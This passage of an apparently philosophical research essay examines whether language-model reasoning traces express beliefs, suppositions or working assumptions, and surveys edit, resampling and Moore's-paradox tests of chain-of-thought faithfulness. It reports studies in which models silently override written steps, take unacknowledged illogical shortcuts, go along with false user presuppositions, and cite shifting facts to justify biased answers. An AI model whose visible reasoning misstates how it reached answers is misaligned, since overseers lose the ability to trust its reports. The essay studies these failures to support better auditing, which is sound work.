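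The list leaves out consciousness, although Frankish's superbeliefs are conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which criticises arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have minds, recommends more caution about attributing consciousness to them than about attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires. We can ask whether a model keeps to a premise without settling whether it is conscious, which a reader of traces cannot settle anyway.

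### Use where only truths will do

A policy that meets these five conditions is a form of acceptance, and Ally's policy about her client would meet them. For superbelief, the model must also be disposed to use the claim in contexts where only truths are acceptable as premises. A model that would not put 408 in a contract until it had checked the product would have accepted the figure without superbelieving it, as in the example of the organiser and the treasurer.

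In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) support the idea that truth sets belief apart. They use "acceptance" more broadly than Cohen does, for any way of regarding a claim as true, including assuming and imagining it. They argue that to think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as acceptance that is regulated for truth and is correct only if the claim is true.

Levy and Mandelbaum (2014), in *The Powers that Bind*, doubt that a premising policy can amount to belief even with this addition. Suppose someone thinks p somewhat more likely than not and decides to rely on it in her most careful deliberations. If she immediately learns that p is false, she will be no more surprised than she would have been before deciding. They conclude that adopting the policy did not give her all the dispositions that go with believing p or raise her confidence in it. If they are right, a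 model that met all six conditions would have an especially strong form of acceptance, but we could not yet say that it believed the claim. The first five conditions would be unaffected, since they are conditions only for acceptance.

### Dispositions and commitments

A commitment, unlike a disposition, can be broken. If the organiser has adopted 408 as a premise and hurriedly writes "418 − 8" further down the page, she has made a mistake, because she is still committed to 408 and has failed to keep to it. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water, but if one fails to dissolve, the cube has not made a mistake. Either we were wrong about it or something interfered.

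Suppose a model writes 408 and, three thousand tokens later, calculates with 418 instead. We could say that it has a strong tendency to use 408 and this was a rare exception, or that it broke its commitment. Both descriptions fit the same text and statistics, but only the second implies that a standard applied to the model.

Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, separates the claim that beliefs do respond to evidence from the claim that they ought to. Running a trace many times and counting the outcomes can only establish claims of the first kind. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise examine internal representations and dispositions to act when asking whether models have beliefs. Such evidence bears directly on whether a model uses a claim and how widely, but showing that the model is committed to the claim requires a further argument.

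Frankish's account includes dispositions. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes him as writing that to possess a supermind is "to be disposed to engage in certain conscious inferential activities". In people, these dispositions rest on a belief that one has adopted a policy and a desire to stick to it, so a person who notices a lapse has a reason to correct it. How a model responds to a lapse is therefore more informative than how rarely it lapses. If it identifies the conflict between 418 and its first line and corrects the sum, that is some evidence that it is following a standard, though training alone may explain the habit, as it may explain R1-Zero's "wait".

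### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether coherence norms apply to language models. These norms concern how a thinker's beliefs should fit together, and the simplest forbids believing both p and not-p. A person who violates this norm is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

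Their argument begins with the claim that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who believes she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake if she isn't, but someone who only imagines it has not. They grant that a model's internal states represent the world and ask what those states are supposed to achieve. In a model that has only learned to predict text, a state serves its purpose if it helps with prediction, even when it misrepresents the world, so it is not a belief. There is also no reason to require the model to be consistent, since the text it learns from contradicts itself.

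Later training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, its states acquire the further function of getting things right and can become beliefs. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so a model whose states have this function ought not to have them. Hofweber and colleagues think that perception, or training on text chosen for its truth, could have the same effect.

They then extend the argument to degrees of belief. To find a model's credence in p, ask it whether p is the case. Add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, as(p), and of all the ways it might disagree, ds(p). Then

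cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose we ask a model whether 24 tickets at 17 euros each cost 408 euros, and it gives a total probability of 0.80 to answers that agree, 0.05 to answers that disagree, and the rest to evasive replies. Leaving out the evasive replies, its credence that they cost 408 euros is 0.80 / 0.85, or about 0.94. If we ask separately whether the tickets do not cost 408 euros and get a credence of 0.16, the two credences add up to 1.10, when the rules of probability require them to add up to 1.

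Accuracy is a reason for a model to avoid incoherent credences. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Credences of 0.94 that the tickets cost 408 and 0.16 that they don't score 0.0292 if the tickets do cost 408 and 1.5892 if they don't. Credences of 0.89 and 0.11 would score 0.0242 and 1.5842, which is more accurate in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent credences, there are others that are more accurate in every case.

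This is harder to apply to traces. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may reward what they believe to be true instead of what is true. R1-Zero's training left a wider gap between reward and truth, because its reward ignored errors in the working. That reward might give final answers the function of being true without giving the same function to the lines before them.

Their measure of credence also covers only what a model reveals when asked, and they say it will not work for models that can lie. It also does not detect acceptance, because a model told to budget 418 for the tickets may correctly answer that they cost 408 and still correctly calculate with 418.

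The most serious limit is that a premising policy has to last from one line to the next, while Hofweber and colleagues defend norms only for the beliefs a model has at one moment. They argue that norms for revising beliefs do not apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. Herrmann and Levinstein are more open to standards over time, and suggest that it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single run, since a model can take in new information from its prompt. In the ticket example, the user's message that the price is 18 euros seems close enough to evidence for this purpose.

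It is also hard to tell whether a model meets the norms. A model that contradicts itself may be failing to be coherent, or it may have learned accurately from incoherent text. To tell these apart, Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model on partly synthetic text whose coherence they could control. They report that its probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, and they take this largely as a sign that the norms have some effect. But a system that merely learned its training text well would show the same pattern.

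Even if a coherence norm applies, violating it need not mean breaking a commitment. A slow clock fails at its function, but it has no commitment to break. Hofweber and colleagues' argument could show that a model makes an error when it writes 408 and then uses 418, but whether the model had committed itself to 408 depends on what, if anything, was keeping the policy in force.

The table gives a test for each condition. The first is an edit test, in which an experimenter changes a claim in the trace and lets the model continue.

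| Condition | Test | What passing would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps use the claim | Change 408 to 418 and see whether the total changes to 410 | Decoration version |
| They use it for its content | Reword the line, keep the amount, and see whether the total stays the same | Influence version |
| The use extends to new occasions | Stop after the claim and try different follow-up questions | Influence version |
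| The model can withdraw the claim for a reason, which ends its use | Say that tickets cost 18 euros and check whether 408 disappears from later sums | Influence version |
| Something keeps the policy in force | Look for a state that sustains the use, disrupt it, and see whether the use stops | Imitation version |
| The model uses the claim where only truths will do | Say that the figure has to be right and see whether the model still relies on 408 | The view that the model accepts the claim without superbelieving it |

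## Telling assertions from suppositions, working assumptions and pretence

A trace might contain the lines "Say the tickets came to 418 euros. Then the group would owe 410." The model uses the first claim for its content, and the claim should pass the edit test, because changing 418 to 428 would change 410 to 420. But the model hasn't committed itself to 418, because it was only trying the figure out. A reader therefore has to work out what kind of attitude the line could express before applying the conditions for a premising policy.

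### Five kinds of written claim

Sanders (2019), in *Commitments of Rationality*, groups belief, acceptance, supposition, presupposition and hypothesizing as "cognitive endorsements", attitudes that fix a claim as given in thought or reasoning. Sanders distinguishes them by their link to truth, their rational basis and their connection to the will. These features are hard to observe in a trace, but how long a claim stays in use is easier to see, and five kinds of endorsement are worth separating by that measure.

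| Kind | Example | Where the model stops using the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supposition | "Say the tickets came to 418. Then the group would owe 410." | Once it has seen what follows |
| Working assumption | "The treasurer wants a margin, so I'll budget 418." | Where the task or purpose ends |
| Provisional conclusion | "That looks like 408, but let me check." | When the check replaces it; if the check confirms it, it becomes settled |
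| Settled conclusion | "24 × 17 = 408." | Only when there is a reason to withdraw it |
| Pretence | A crooked ticket seller in a story says, "That'll be 418." | Where the performance ends, and the model's own sums use 408 throughout |

A working assumption is Bratman's acceptance in a context, like the couple's figure of 80,000 euros for the building work. It differs from a supposition because the model decides something on the strength of it. Pretence is easiest to recognise when another claim is doing the work behind it. If the story goes on to mention that the seller has pocketed 10 euros, the model needed the true price to write that. (Whether everything a model writes is a kind of role-play is a question about the whole model, and comparing lines in a trace will not answer it.)

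Staffel, in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, illustrates provisional conclusions with a logic student, Una, who has to say whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever the truth values of its parts. Her credence starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after she writes out a truth table, and reaches virtual certainty after she checks with a proof. Staffel calls the attitudes along the way transitional and the one that ends the deliberation terminal. A transitional attitude reflects how the reasoning is going, and the reasoner discards it as soon as the reasoning moves on. People are reluctant to assert it or act on it, and if asked, they tend to add that they still need to think.

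In another version of the case, Una runs out of time after the truth table and writes "tautology" on the test sheet anyway. A model that reaches its length limit may be in the same position. Its final answer will look like any other, even though it depends on something the model would have checked if it had had more room.

Some intermediate lines are settled rather than provisional. In Staffel's example, Detective Fletcher is still working out who committed a murder when she notices that the cigarette butts at the scene have filters. She has only seen the suspect smoke filterless cigarettes, so she becomes very confident that he didn't drop the butts. That attitude is terminal because it ends her deliberation about the cigarettes, even though the murder is unsolved. Similarly, "24 × 17 = 408" can settle what the tickets cost before the total bill has been worked out.

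Staffel also denies that transitional attitudes are a form of acceptance, because they are credences and suspended judgments, and neither involves treating a claim as true. So if a model writes "probably 408" and then subtracts 8 from 408, the line is both a provisional conclusion and a working assumption. The model has expressed some confidence in the figure and has also taken it as a premise, at least for now.

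### A proof by contradiction, line by line

A user asks a model to prove that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of two whole numbers equals it. The trace might run as follows.

| Line | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assume that √2 is rational. | Opens a supposition |
| 2 | Then √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor above 1. | Holds only under line 1 |
| 3 | Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a² is even. | Holds only under line 1 |
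| 4 | The square of an odd number is always odd. | Settled, whether or not line 1 is true |
| 5 | So a is even, and we can write a = 2c. | Holds only under line 1 |
| 6 | Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even too. | Holds only under line 1 |
| 7 | But then a and b share the factor 2, which contradicts line 2. | Contradiction, still under line 1 |
| 8 | So √2 is irrational. | Discharges the supposition; settled conclusion |

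Discharging a supposition means you stop relying on it and state a result that doesn't depend on it. Only line 1 contains a word that marks it as a supposition. "So a is even" is phrased as a plain assertion, but there is no such number a, and a model that believed line 5 would have misunderstood its own proof. Line 4 appears among the suppositional lines but doesn't depend on them, so the model can still use it after line 8.

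*Generative Logic* (2025), which describes a deterministic symbolic proof program rather than a language model, gives exact rules for this. Every statement holds in a scope. An inner scope contains what follows under one extra assumption. The program can use statements from the surrounding scopes inside it, but not the reverse. When the inner scope reaches its goal, the program moves the result outside without the assumption and deletes the rest. The result can be a conditional. Under these rules, the language model may keep "if the tickets cost 418, the group owes 410" from its supposition about 418, but neither number on its own.

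When a language model reaches line 8, the first seven lines normally stay in its context and continue to influence every later token. If the model keeps the supposition out of its later reasoning, it does so even though "√2 is rational" is still in its context.

### Why the wording misleads

The word "assume" introduces a supposition in line 1 of the proof, a working assumption in "assume a price of 418 for the budget", and a provisional conclusion in "I assume the voucher covers the whole group, but I'll check". A reader cannot tell from the word alone which is meant.

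The opposite problem is a guess with no marker. A model may write "the voucher covers the whole group" when the user never said so. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) lists hidden assumptions, meaning the use of conditions that the problem does not supply, among the four failures that dominate reasoning models' proofs. An auditor who looks only for words like "suppose" and "assume" will miss these unmarked guesses.

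A model's comments on its own steps help a little. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) breaks traces into steps and labels the relations between them. In mathematics and science traces from three reasoning models, 78.1% of the steps that received a positive comment were correct, compared with 66.2% of those that received an uncertain comment and 45.6% of those that received a negative one. The comments therefore track correctness to some extent, but more than a fifth of the steps with positive comments were wrong, and the models went on to use some steps after expressing doubt about them.

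A better sign is the claim's scope, or where the model uses it and where it stops. If a trace calculates with 418 for three lines and then returns to 408 without any new information about the price, 418 was probably a supposition. If it uses 418 for every budgeting question and 408 when the user asks what the tickets really cost, 418 was a working assumption. If a short trace ends before the difference shows, the only way to tell is to continue it with a question from outside the suspected scope, such as "What do 24 tickets cost?"

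### Whether models keep suppositions within their scope

Lee and colleagues define an "assumption" step as a premise that the text marks as not necessarily true and whose scope covers the steps that depend on it. Human annotators labelled 31 traces, with high agreement, and language models then labelled 1,260 more, which came from five models working on competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics. The resulting graphs contained 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 patterns of search in which the model followed up one option at a time. These two kinds of pattern covered 41.9% of the assumption steps. Some of the rest may be working assumptions that were never meant to be discharged.

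The study also found that, in the reasoning models, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no link to the final answer, 14.4% fed into a wrong answer and 6.0% into a right one. Lee and colleagues add that a false statement that follows from a deliberately false assumption should not count as an ordinary error. For example, "So a is even" is not a mistake in the proof that √2 is irrational. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, allow for this when they turn puzzle traces into graphs. They check claims against a puzzle-specific program and label tentative ones separately.

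The links behind the 79.6% describe how the text reads, so the figure is weak evidence that models keep discarded claims out of their answers. The automatic labelling of links was also only moderately accurate, with an F1 score of 0.646 against the human labels, where 1 would be perfect. The links also match the model's processing poorly. Lee and colleagues compared them with a measure that hides one step from the model and records how much the probabilities of a later step change. In one model's mathematics traces, that measure predicted the links not much better than connecting each step to its nearest predecessors did. A supposition may therefore look closed in the text while its lines still affect what the model writes.

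How a model closes a line of thought seems to affect whether it returns to it. *ARBOR* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, returned far less often to branches of reasoning it had rejected than to those it had merely abandoned. An explicit "this can't work" resembles the discharge in line 8 more than a change of subject does. But the model sometimes rejected a branch that would have worked and rarely went back to it, and such an error wasted 37.5% of the trace. The result bears on scope only indirectly, because returning to a branch is different from accidentally carrying a claim out of it.

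Formal proofs allow a stricter check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a proof checker with an "assumption base", the set of claims a proof may rely on at a given point. In one example, the model had "not-C or A" and the assumption not-C, and planned to derive A. But not-C makes "not-C or A" true whether or not A is, so nothing follows about A. The checker reported that A was not in the assumption base.

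An ordinary trace has no such checker, and models are poor substitutes for one. On every task in *ARBOR*'s tests, the model's own verification caught under a third of the derivations that its state did not support. A reader can do the checker's work by hand, listing for each step which suppositions are still open and what the step relies on.

### Premises that the model has learned are false

A model is most likely to abandon a premise that contradicts what it learned in training. Suppose a user writes, "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Which country would it be in?" To answer "Italy", the model has to take the tower's location from the user and Rome's location from what it has learned. It will answer "France" if it uses the tower's real location instead.

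*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested this combination by giving models premises that changed one link in a network of facts, then asking questions that required two links. Models often relied on their stored knowledge instead. The study calls the two recurring failures "context-ignoring" and "context-overfitting". Answering "France" would be context-ignoring, while repeating "Rome" from the premise without recalling its country would be context-overfitting. Both failures persisted across prompting strategies and fine-tuning, and simple fine-tuning also tended to teach shortcuts or damage the model's knowledge.

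In context-ignoring, information from outside a supposition affects the reasoning within it, whereas the danger in the proof about √2 was that a supposition would affect reasoning outside it. The model stops using the premise before its scope has ended, so in that instance it hasn't kept even a short-lived policy of using it. People face a similar difficulty on Soter's account, since a person who accepts a claim against her beliefs has to stop those beliefs from guiding her reasoning.

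The leak is hard to measure. If a model does worse on invented documents than on real ones, the invented documents may just be harder. *MemoReason* (2026) addresses this by generating factual and fictitious versions from the same annotated templates, which keeps the document's structure and the question's logic fixed. Performance was still lower on the fictitious versions. This suggests that stored knowledge helps models on the factual ones, where they can seem to be reasoning from the text when they partly remember the answer. Examining the wrong answers would be necessary to show that a stored fact had displaced a premise.

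A model can also adopt a premise at the first step of its reasoning and drop it at the third. *CRiT-QA* (2026) therefore replaces a whole chain of facts with counterfactual ones and adds distracting material in controlled stages. Earlier tests changed only a single question or link, so they could not show whether a model keeps to a supposition over several steps.

### When the user's premise is wrong

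"If the tickets cost 418 euros, what do we owe?" asks the model to suppose a price, whereas "Since the tickets cost 418 euros, what do we owe?" presupposes it. If the tickets actually cost 408 euros, the helpful reply to the second question corrects the price. *CRiT-QA* describes two benchmarks from 2023 that test these different skills. CREPE tests whether a model detects and corrects false presuppositions in questions, while IFQA tests whether it can combine counterfactual presuppositions with real facts. A model would do badly on CREPE if it went along with every premise, and on IFQA if it corrected every one.

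Reasoning models have trouble telling assertions from suppositions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models, as they stood in December 2025, on queries that presupposed claims with varying strength. The models agreed more often when the presupposition was stronger, whether the claim was true or false. Reasoning made them more accurate but also more decisive, so they gave some wrong answers more confidently.

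In the traces behind those wrong answers, the model often expressed uncertainty and picked facts that suited the user's claim. Even if it had accepted the claim for the purposes of the conversation without believing it, as Ally does with her client's innocence, that would license only a conditional reply, such as "taking your figure of 418, you owe 410". It wouldn't license telling the user that the claim is true.

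### Moore's paradox

Ally can say, "I'm taking it as a premise that he's innocent, but I don't believe he is," but she can't sensibly say, "He's innocent, but I don't believe he is." The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like the second in 1942. They are puzzling because they are absurd to say even though they could be true. Ally's client may well be innocent without her believing it.

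The usual explanation is that asserting something represents the speaker as believing it. Write B(p) for "the speaker believes p" and A(p) for "the speaker accepts p". Then:

- asserting "p and not B(p)" represents the speaker as having B(p), which the sentence goes on to deny;
- asserting "A(p) and not B(p)" represents the speaker as having B(A(p)), a belief about her own policy, which is compatible with not believing p.

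Readers of traces can therefore quickly test a line by adding "though I don't believe it." "Suppose √2 is rational, though I don't believe it" is fine, and so is "I'll budget 418, though I don't believe that's the price." "24 × 17 = 408, though I don't believe it" is absurd, so the original line has the form of an assertion. The test has to take scope into account, because "So a is even, though I don't believe it" sounds wrong on its own but is fine under the supposition that √2 is rational.

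Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models can tell the difference. They selected 200 simple model-generated claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each a paradoxical ending ("but I don't believe that"), a harmless one and a contradictory one. Twelve models, eleven of them open-weight, judged whether it made sense for a speaker to say each sentence sincerely. Overall, the models ranked the paradoxical sentences between the harmless ones and the contradictions, as people do.

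In another test, Robin reads the first half of the sentence from a worksheet at a teacher's request, then adds, "but I don't believe that." Reading aloud doesn't represent her as believing anything, so the absurdity should disappear. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the paradoxical sentence 53 percentage points more often when Robin read it than when she asserted it. The classroom setting raised acceptance of the harmless sentence by only 6 points. Acceptance of a paradoxical sentence that Robin did not read from the sheet, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", fell by 4 points. The models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting the claim, not just to the words or the setting.

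Zheng and colleagues then asked whether these judgements came from reasoning about Robin. They described twelve situations and had each model rate what Robin would say in each. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and had it rate which situation she was probably in. The two sets of ratings often disagreed. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't. Most of the models ruled out her saying "It's safe, but I don't believe it is" in that situation. But when given only the sentence, they rated that situation as a likely source.

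Reasoning increased this kind of mismatch. Of the situations where a model had ruled out the sentence, it still considered some possible after hearing the sentence. That share ranged from 2% to 34% across the model families without reasoning, and from 27% to 58% with reasoning.

The traces suggest that the models applied a remembered rule. Zheng and colleagues analysed 1,741 traces. In 70% of those where the sentence came without context, the model rejected it by naming the paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. No trace derived what Robin could properly assert from her evidence and beliefs. They treat the traces as behaviour, not as proof of the underlying mechanism, but the mismatched ratings support the same conclusion.

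All these questions were about Robin. A model can know that Robin shouldn't assert what she doesn't believe and still not follow that rule when it writes "24 × 17 = 408" in its own trace.

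## Testing whether later steps use the claim as a premise

The first line of the ticket trace, "24 × 17 = 408", is written as an assertion, and nothing around it marks it as a supposition. But the model may not have used it, because it could have recalculated the whole bill from the question. An edit test can check whether later steps used the line.

### The edit test

1. Run the model on the question and pick a claim from its trace.
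2. Choose a replacement and work out in advance what would follow from it. If 408 becomes 398, the bill becomes 398 − 8 = 390.
3. Put the replacement in the trace and delete everything after it. If "408 − 8 = 400" stayed in place, the model could copy its answer from there.
4. Let the model continue from the edited text many times, because each continuation depends on random draws.
5. Do the same from the unedited text, cut at the same point.
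6. Sort the continuations by the conclusion they reach and by whether they comment on the changed line.

Write p for the original claim, p* for the edited one and q* for the conclusion that follows from p*. The premise effect is the difference the edit makes to the probability of q*:

premise effect = P(q* | trace with p*) − P(q* | trace with p)

The second term accounts for runs that would have reached q* anyway, for example because of an error in the subtraction. Here are invented results for the ticket question, with 100 continuations of each kind.

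| Outcome | First line says 398 | First line says 408 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 390 | 60 | 1 |
| Says that 398 is wrong and answers 400 | 25 | 0 |
| Answers 400 without comment | 15 | 99 |

The premise effect is 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59. With 100 runs of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.10. With only eight of each, it would be about ±0.35.

Only answers of 390 count towards the effect. If the model answered 412, the edit would have affected it, but 412 doesn't follow from 398. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses the same rule on questions that link several facts. A step passes only if the final answer matches what the altered step implies. The prompt also contains the facts needed to get from the altered step to that answer, because without them a model could rely on the step and still fail to reach it.

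### Following, retracting and overriding

The 60 runs in which the model answered 390 are evidence for the first condition on a premising policy, that later steps use the claim. The question gave the model enough information to find the right product, but it continued from 398. These runs also give some support to the second condition, that the model uses the claim for its content, because the total changed by exactly as much as the claim did.

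In the 25 runs with an open retraction, the model writes something like "Wait, 24 × 17 is 408, not 398" and subtracts the voucher from 408. These runs lower the premise effect, but they fit a premising policy well, since someone with such a policy can still reject the premise. Correcting a line before going on makes sense only if later steps would otherwise rely on it. If the model writes "wait" or expresses a doubt but still subtracts from 398, the run belongs with the 60.

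The 15 silent overrides count against the first condition. The first line gives 398, but the total is based on 408, and nothing in the trace connects the two figures. The model may have multiplied 24 by 17 again, or corrected the figure internally without writing the correction down, but in either case it did not use the written line as a premise.

The premise effect therefore needs the other two counts beside it. Suppose a second model also answers 390 in 60 runs but silently overrides the claim in the remaining 40. Its premise effect is 0.59 too. But the first model used 398 in 60 of the 75 runs where it let the figure stand, or 80%, and the second in only 60%. *RFEval* (2026) draws the same distinctions after inserting flawed reasoning into a model's input. It classes a response as faithful if it follows the flaw to a wrong answer or openly corrects it, and as unfaithful if it corrects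 the flaw silently. ("Faithful" is the usual machine-learning term for reasoning text that matches how the model reached its answer.)

The edited trace gives only indirect evidence that the model used the written 408 in the original. In the original, the written 408 and the numbers in the question both lead to 400, so the model could have reached the answer from either one alone. The edit makes them conflict. If the answer then usually follows the written line, the model was probably also using that line when the two agreed.

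### Controls for content

The model could produce a premise effect of 0.59 without using the meaning of the line, for example by just subtracting 8 from the nearest number. Three further versions of the test help to rule this out.

- Reword the edited claim as "the tickets come to three hundred and ninety-eight euros". The model should answer 390 about as often as before.
- Move the claim, so that a sentence about the voucher or the meeting point comes between it and the subtraction. If the effect vanishes, the model was probably picking up whatever number came last.
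- Change a line that has no bearing on the bill, such as the time at which the group meets. Answers of 390 should stay as rare as in the unedited runs.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* includes a control of the last kind for a test on the model's internal activations, the vectors it computes for each token. The experimenters record the activations where the model states an altered step, then substitute them at the matching step of a normal run. They also substitute them at a random place where the model states no step, to check whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer.

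### Inserted mistakes before reasoning models

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the edit test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, and its traces averaged only four sentences. A second model rewrote one sentence of a trace to contain a mistake, the assistant continued from there, and the researchers recorded how often its multiple-choice answer changed.

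The results varied widely by task. On their scale, 0 means mistakes never change the answer. AQuA, a set of algebra problems, scored 0.52, whereas ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, scored 0.07. The assistant already got 96% of the science questions right without writing any reasoning, compared with 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed its trace much less. That can't be the whole explanation, because a set of logic questions had the second-highest score, 0.31, even though writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

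Lanham and colleagues counted any change of answer, which is a looser standard than the premise effect. In one question about the share of a population that owned at least four televisions, the inserted mistake changed a figure from 24% to 20%. The assistant correctly calculated a share of 6% from the edited figure, but 6% was not among the options, and it chose 4.67% instead. Its reasoning followed the edited claim exactly, but its final choice shows only that the answer changed.

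When the answer stays the same, this scoring also can't distinguish an open retraction from a silent override. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in correct solutions to arithmetic word problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, then separated the two by reading how each model continued. All three models recovered more often when the researchers added 101 to a number than when they added 1. The larger errors led GPT-4 to make more open retractions and fewer silent overrides, while the other two models' extra recoveries were mostly silent.

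All three models also retracted openly more often when the prompt told them to notice and fix mistakes. Yee and colleagues conclude that open and silent recoveries come from different mechanisms, since a single change can push them in opposite directions. That is a good reason to report the two kinds separately. They also tried using a language model to sort the recoveries but could not make it accurate enough, so anyone who relies on automatic labels should check a sample by hand.

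### Recovery in reasoning models

Reasoning models recover from inserted errors far more reliably. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, changed the text there and sampled eight continuations. Some changes introduced errors, such as a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact, while others only added noise, such as a Wikipedia paragraph.

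In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly every problem. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered worst. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

If a model nearly always gets back to its original answer, the premise effect of the inserted step is low. Whether this is evidence that the model didn't use the step depends on how it got back. Von Recum and colleagues had a classifier check the 20 sentences after each change for doubt about the preceding reasoning. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed such doubt. The share rose sharply after every kind of change except rewording, and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one trace, the experimenters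 inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model openly retracted it, writing "Wait, no, that's not quite right" before going back to the condition in the problem.

We can't tell from these results how many recoveries were silent, because the main score counts right answers and would group the 25 retractions with the 15 silent overrides from the ticket example. The doubt score is an average over sentences, and doubt doesn't always lead to a retraction. When the experimenters inserted a correct step written by another model, one reasoning model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and continued from that step.

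High recovery rates may also overstate how well models deal with their own mistakes. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that final-answer accuracy dropped by 40% on average when the model's own first step hadn't reached the right answer, compared with traces where it had. Difficulty explains part of this, since hard questions tend to produce both bad first steps and bad final answers, but the drop was still 33% among the easier questions. A model seems more likely to continue from a false claim when it can't easily detect the error.

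Von Recum and colleagues also found that rewording, used as a control, can itself do harm. They had another model rewrite the whole trace up to the cut while keeping its content. This hurt accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false ones, and halved the rate of doubt. Early rewording also made the rest of the trace about 60% shorter in four of the five models they compared. The rewriting had removed the hedges and second thoughts, and the models continued in the more confident style.

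Paraphrasing made little difference to the performance of the assistant Lanham and colleagues tested, but its short traces probably had less self-checking to lose. For a reasoning model, it is safer to reword only the claim and to use the same wording in the runs that keep the original figure, so that any loss of caution affects both sets of runs.

### Silent corrections and shortcuts in unedited traces

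Models can override a claim silently even when no experimenter has tampered with it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for silent corrections in unedited traces. In one, GPT-4o had to find how many bananas were in Raj's basket, given that he had eaten 70 and the basket held twice as many. It wrote "y = 2 × y", which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it wrote "y = 2 × 70 = 140" without mentioning the earlier equation, and went on to get the right answer.

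Silent corrections were rare, appearing in between 0% and 2.14% of correct responses across five models without extended reasoning and three sets of mathematics and science problems. Arcuschin and colleagues report this as a negative result. They think the models had probably memorised some of the answers, because the problems were older than the models' training data. A model that remembers the answer 400 can write it after any first line. They did not run this check on reasoning models, so the result doesn't show how common silent corrections are in long traces.

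They found more of what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, and checked the correct responses for plainly illogical steps that the model never acknowledged as such. One problem asked which whole numbers n allow a certain equation to have solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for n = 2, which failed, then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The conclusion is correct, but one failed example doesn't support it.

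When a newer model judged the steps, it found shortcuts in 10% to 23% of the correct responses from the three reasoning models and 28% to 43% of those from the other three. The edit test is hard to apply to a step like this. If we replaced the failed example with a different failed example, no particular conclusion would follow, so we would have no q* to look for. A reader doesn't need the test here, because checking the logic shows that the written premise doesn't establish the conclusion.

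Arcuschin and colleagues also asked models the same comparison in both directions, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and cited different release dates for the same film to justify it. An answer can hardly depend on a date that changes to suit it. By their criteria, this bias affected 13.5% of 4,834 question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Different wording may have prompted the models to recall different facts, but in a typical model, 18% of the affected pairs used the same facts and changed the argument. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a trace is more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for certifying it.

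### Resampling a sentence instead of editing it

An experimenter can also delete a sentence and let the model write something else in its place. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025), using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences. For every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. They discarded runs from the second group in which the new sentence meant the same as the old one, then compared the two groups' final answers.

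Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer most, while calculations and recalled facts affected it less. The first line of the ticket trace would probably score close to zero on this measure, because a model that didn't write "24 × 17 = 408" there would write it soon afterwards.

But a low resampling score doesn't mean the model doesn't use the product. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the trace after each sentence and forced the model to answer, calculations had the largest effect. The model needed their results, but its earlier plan had already made it likely to do the calculations. Resampling measures how much it mattered that the model wrote a sentence at that point, while the edit test measures whether the model uses the sentence's content.

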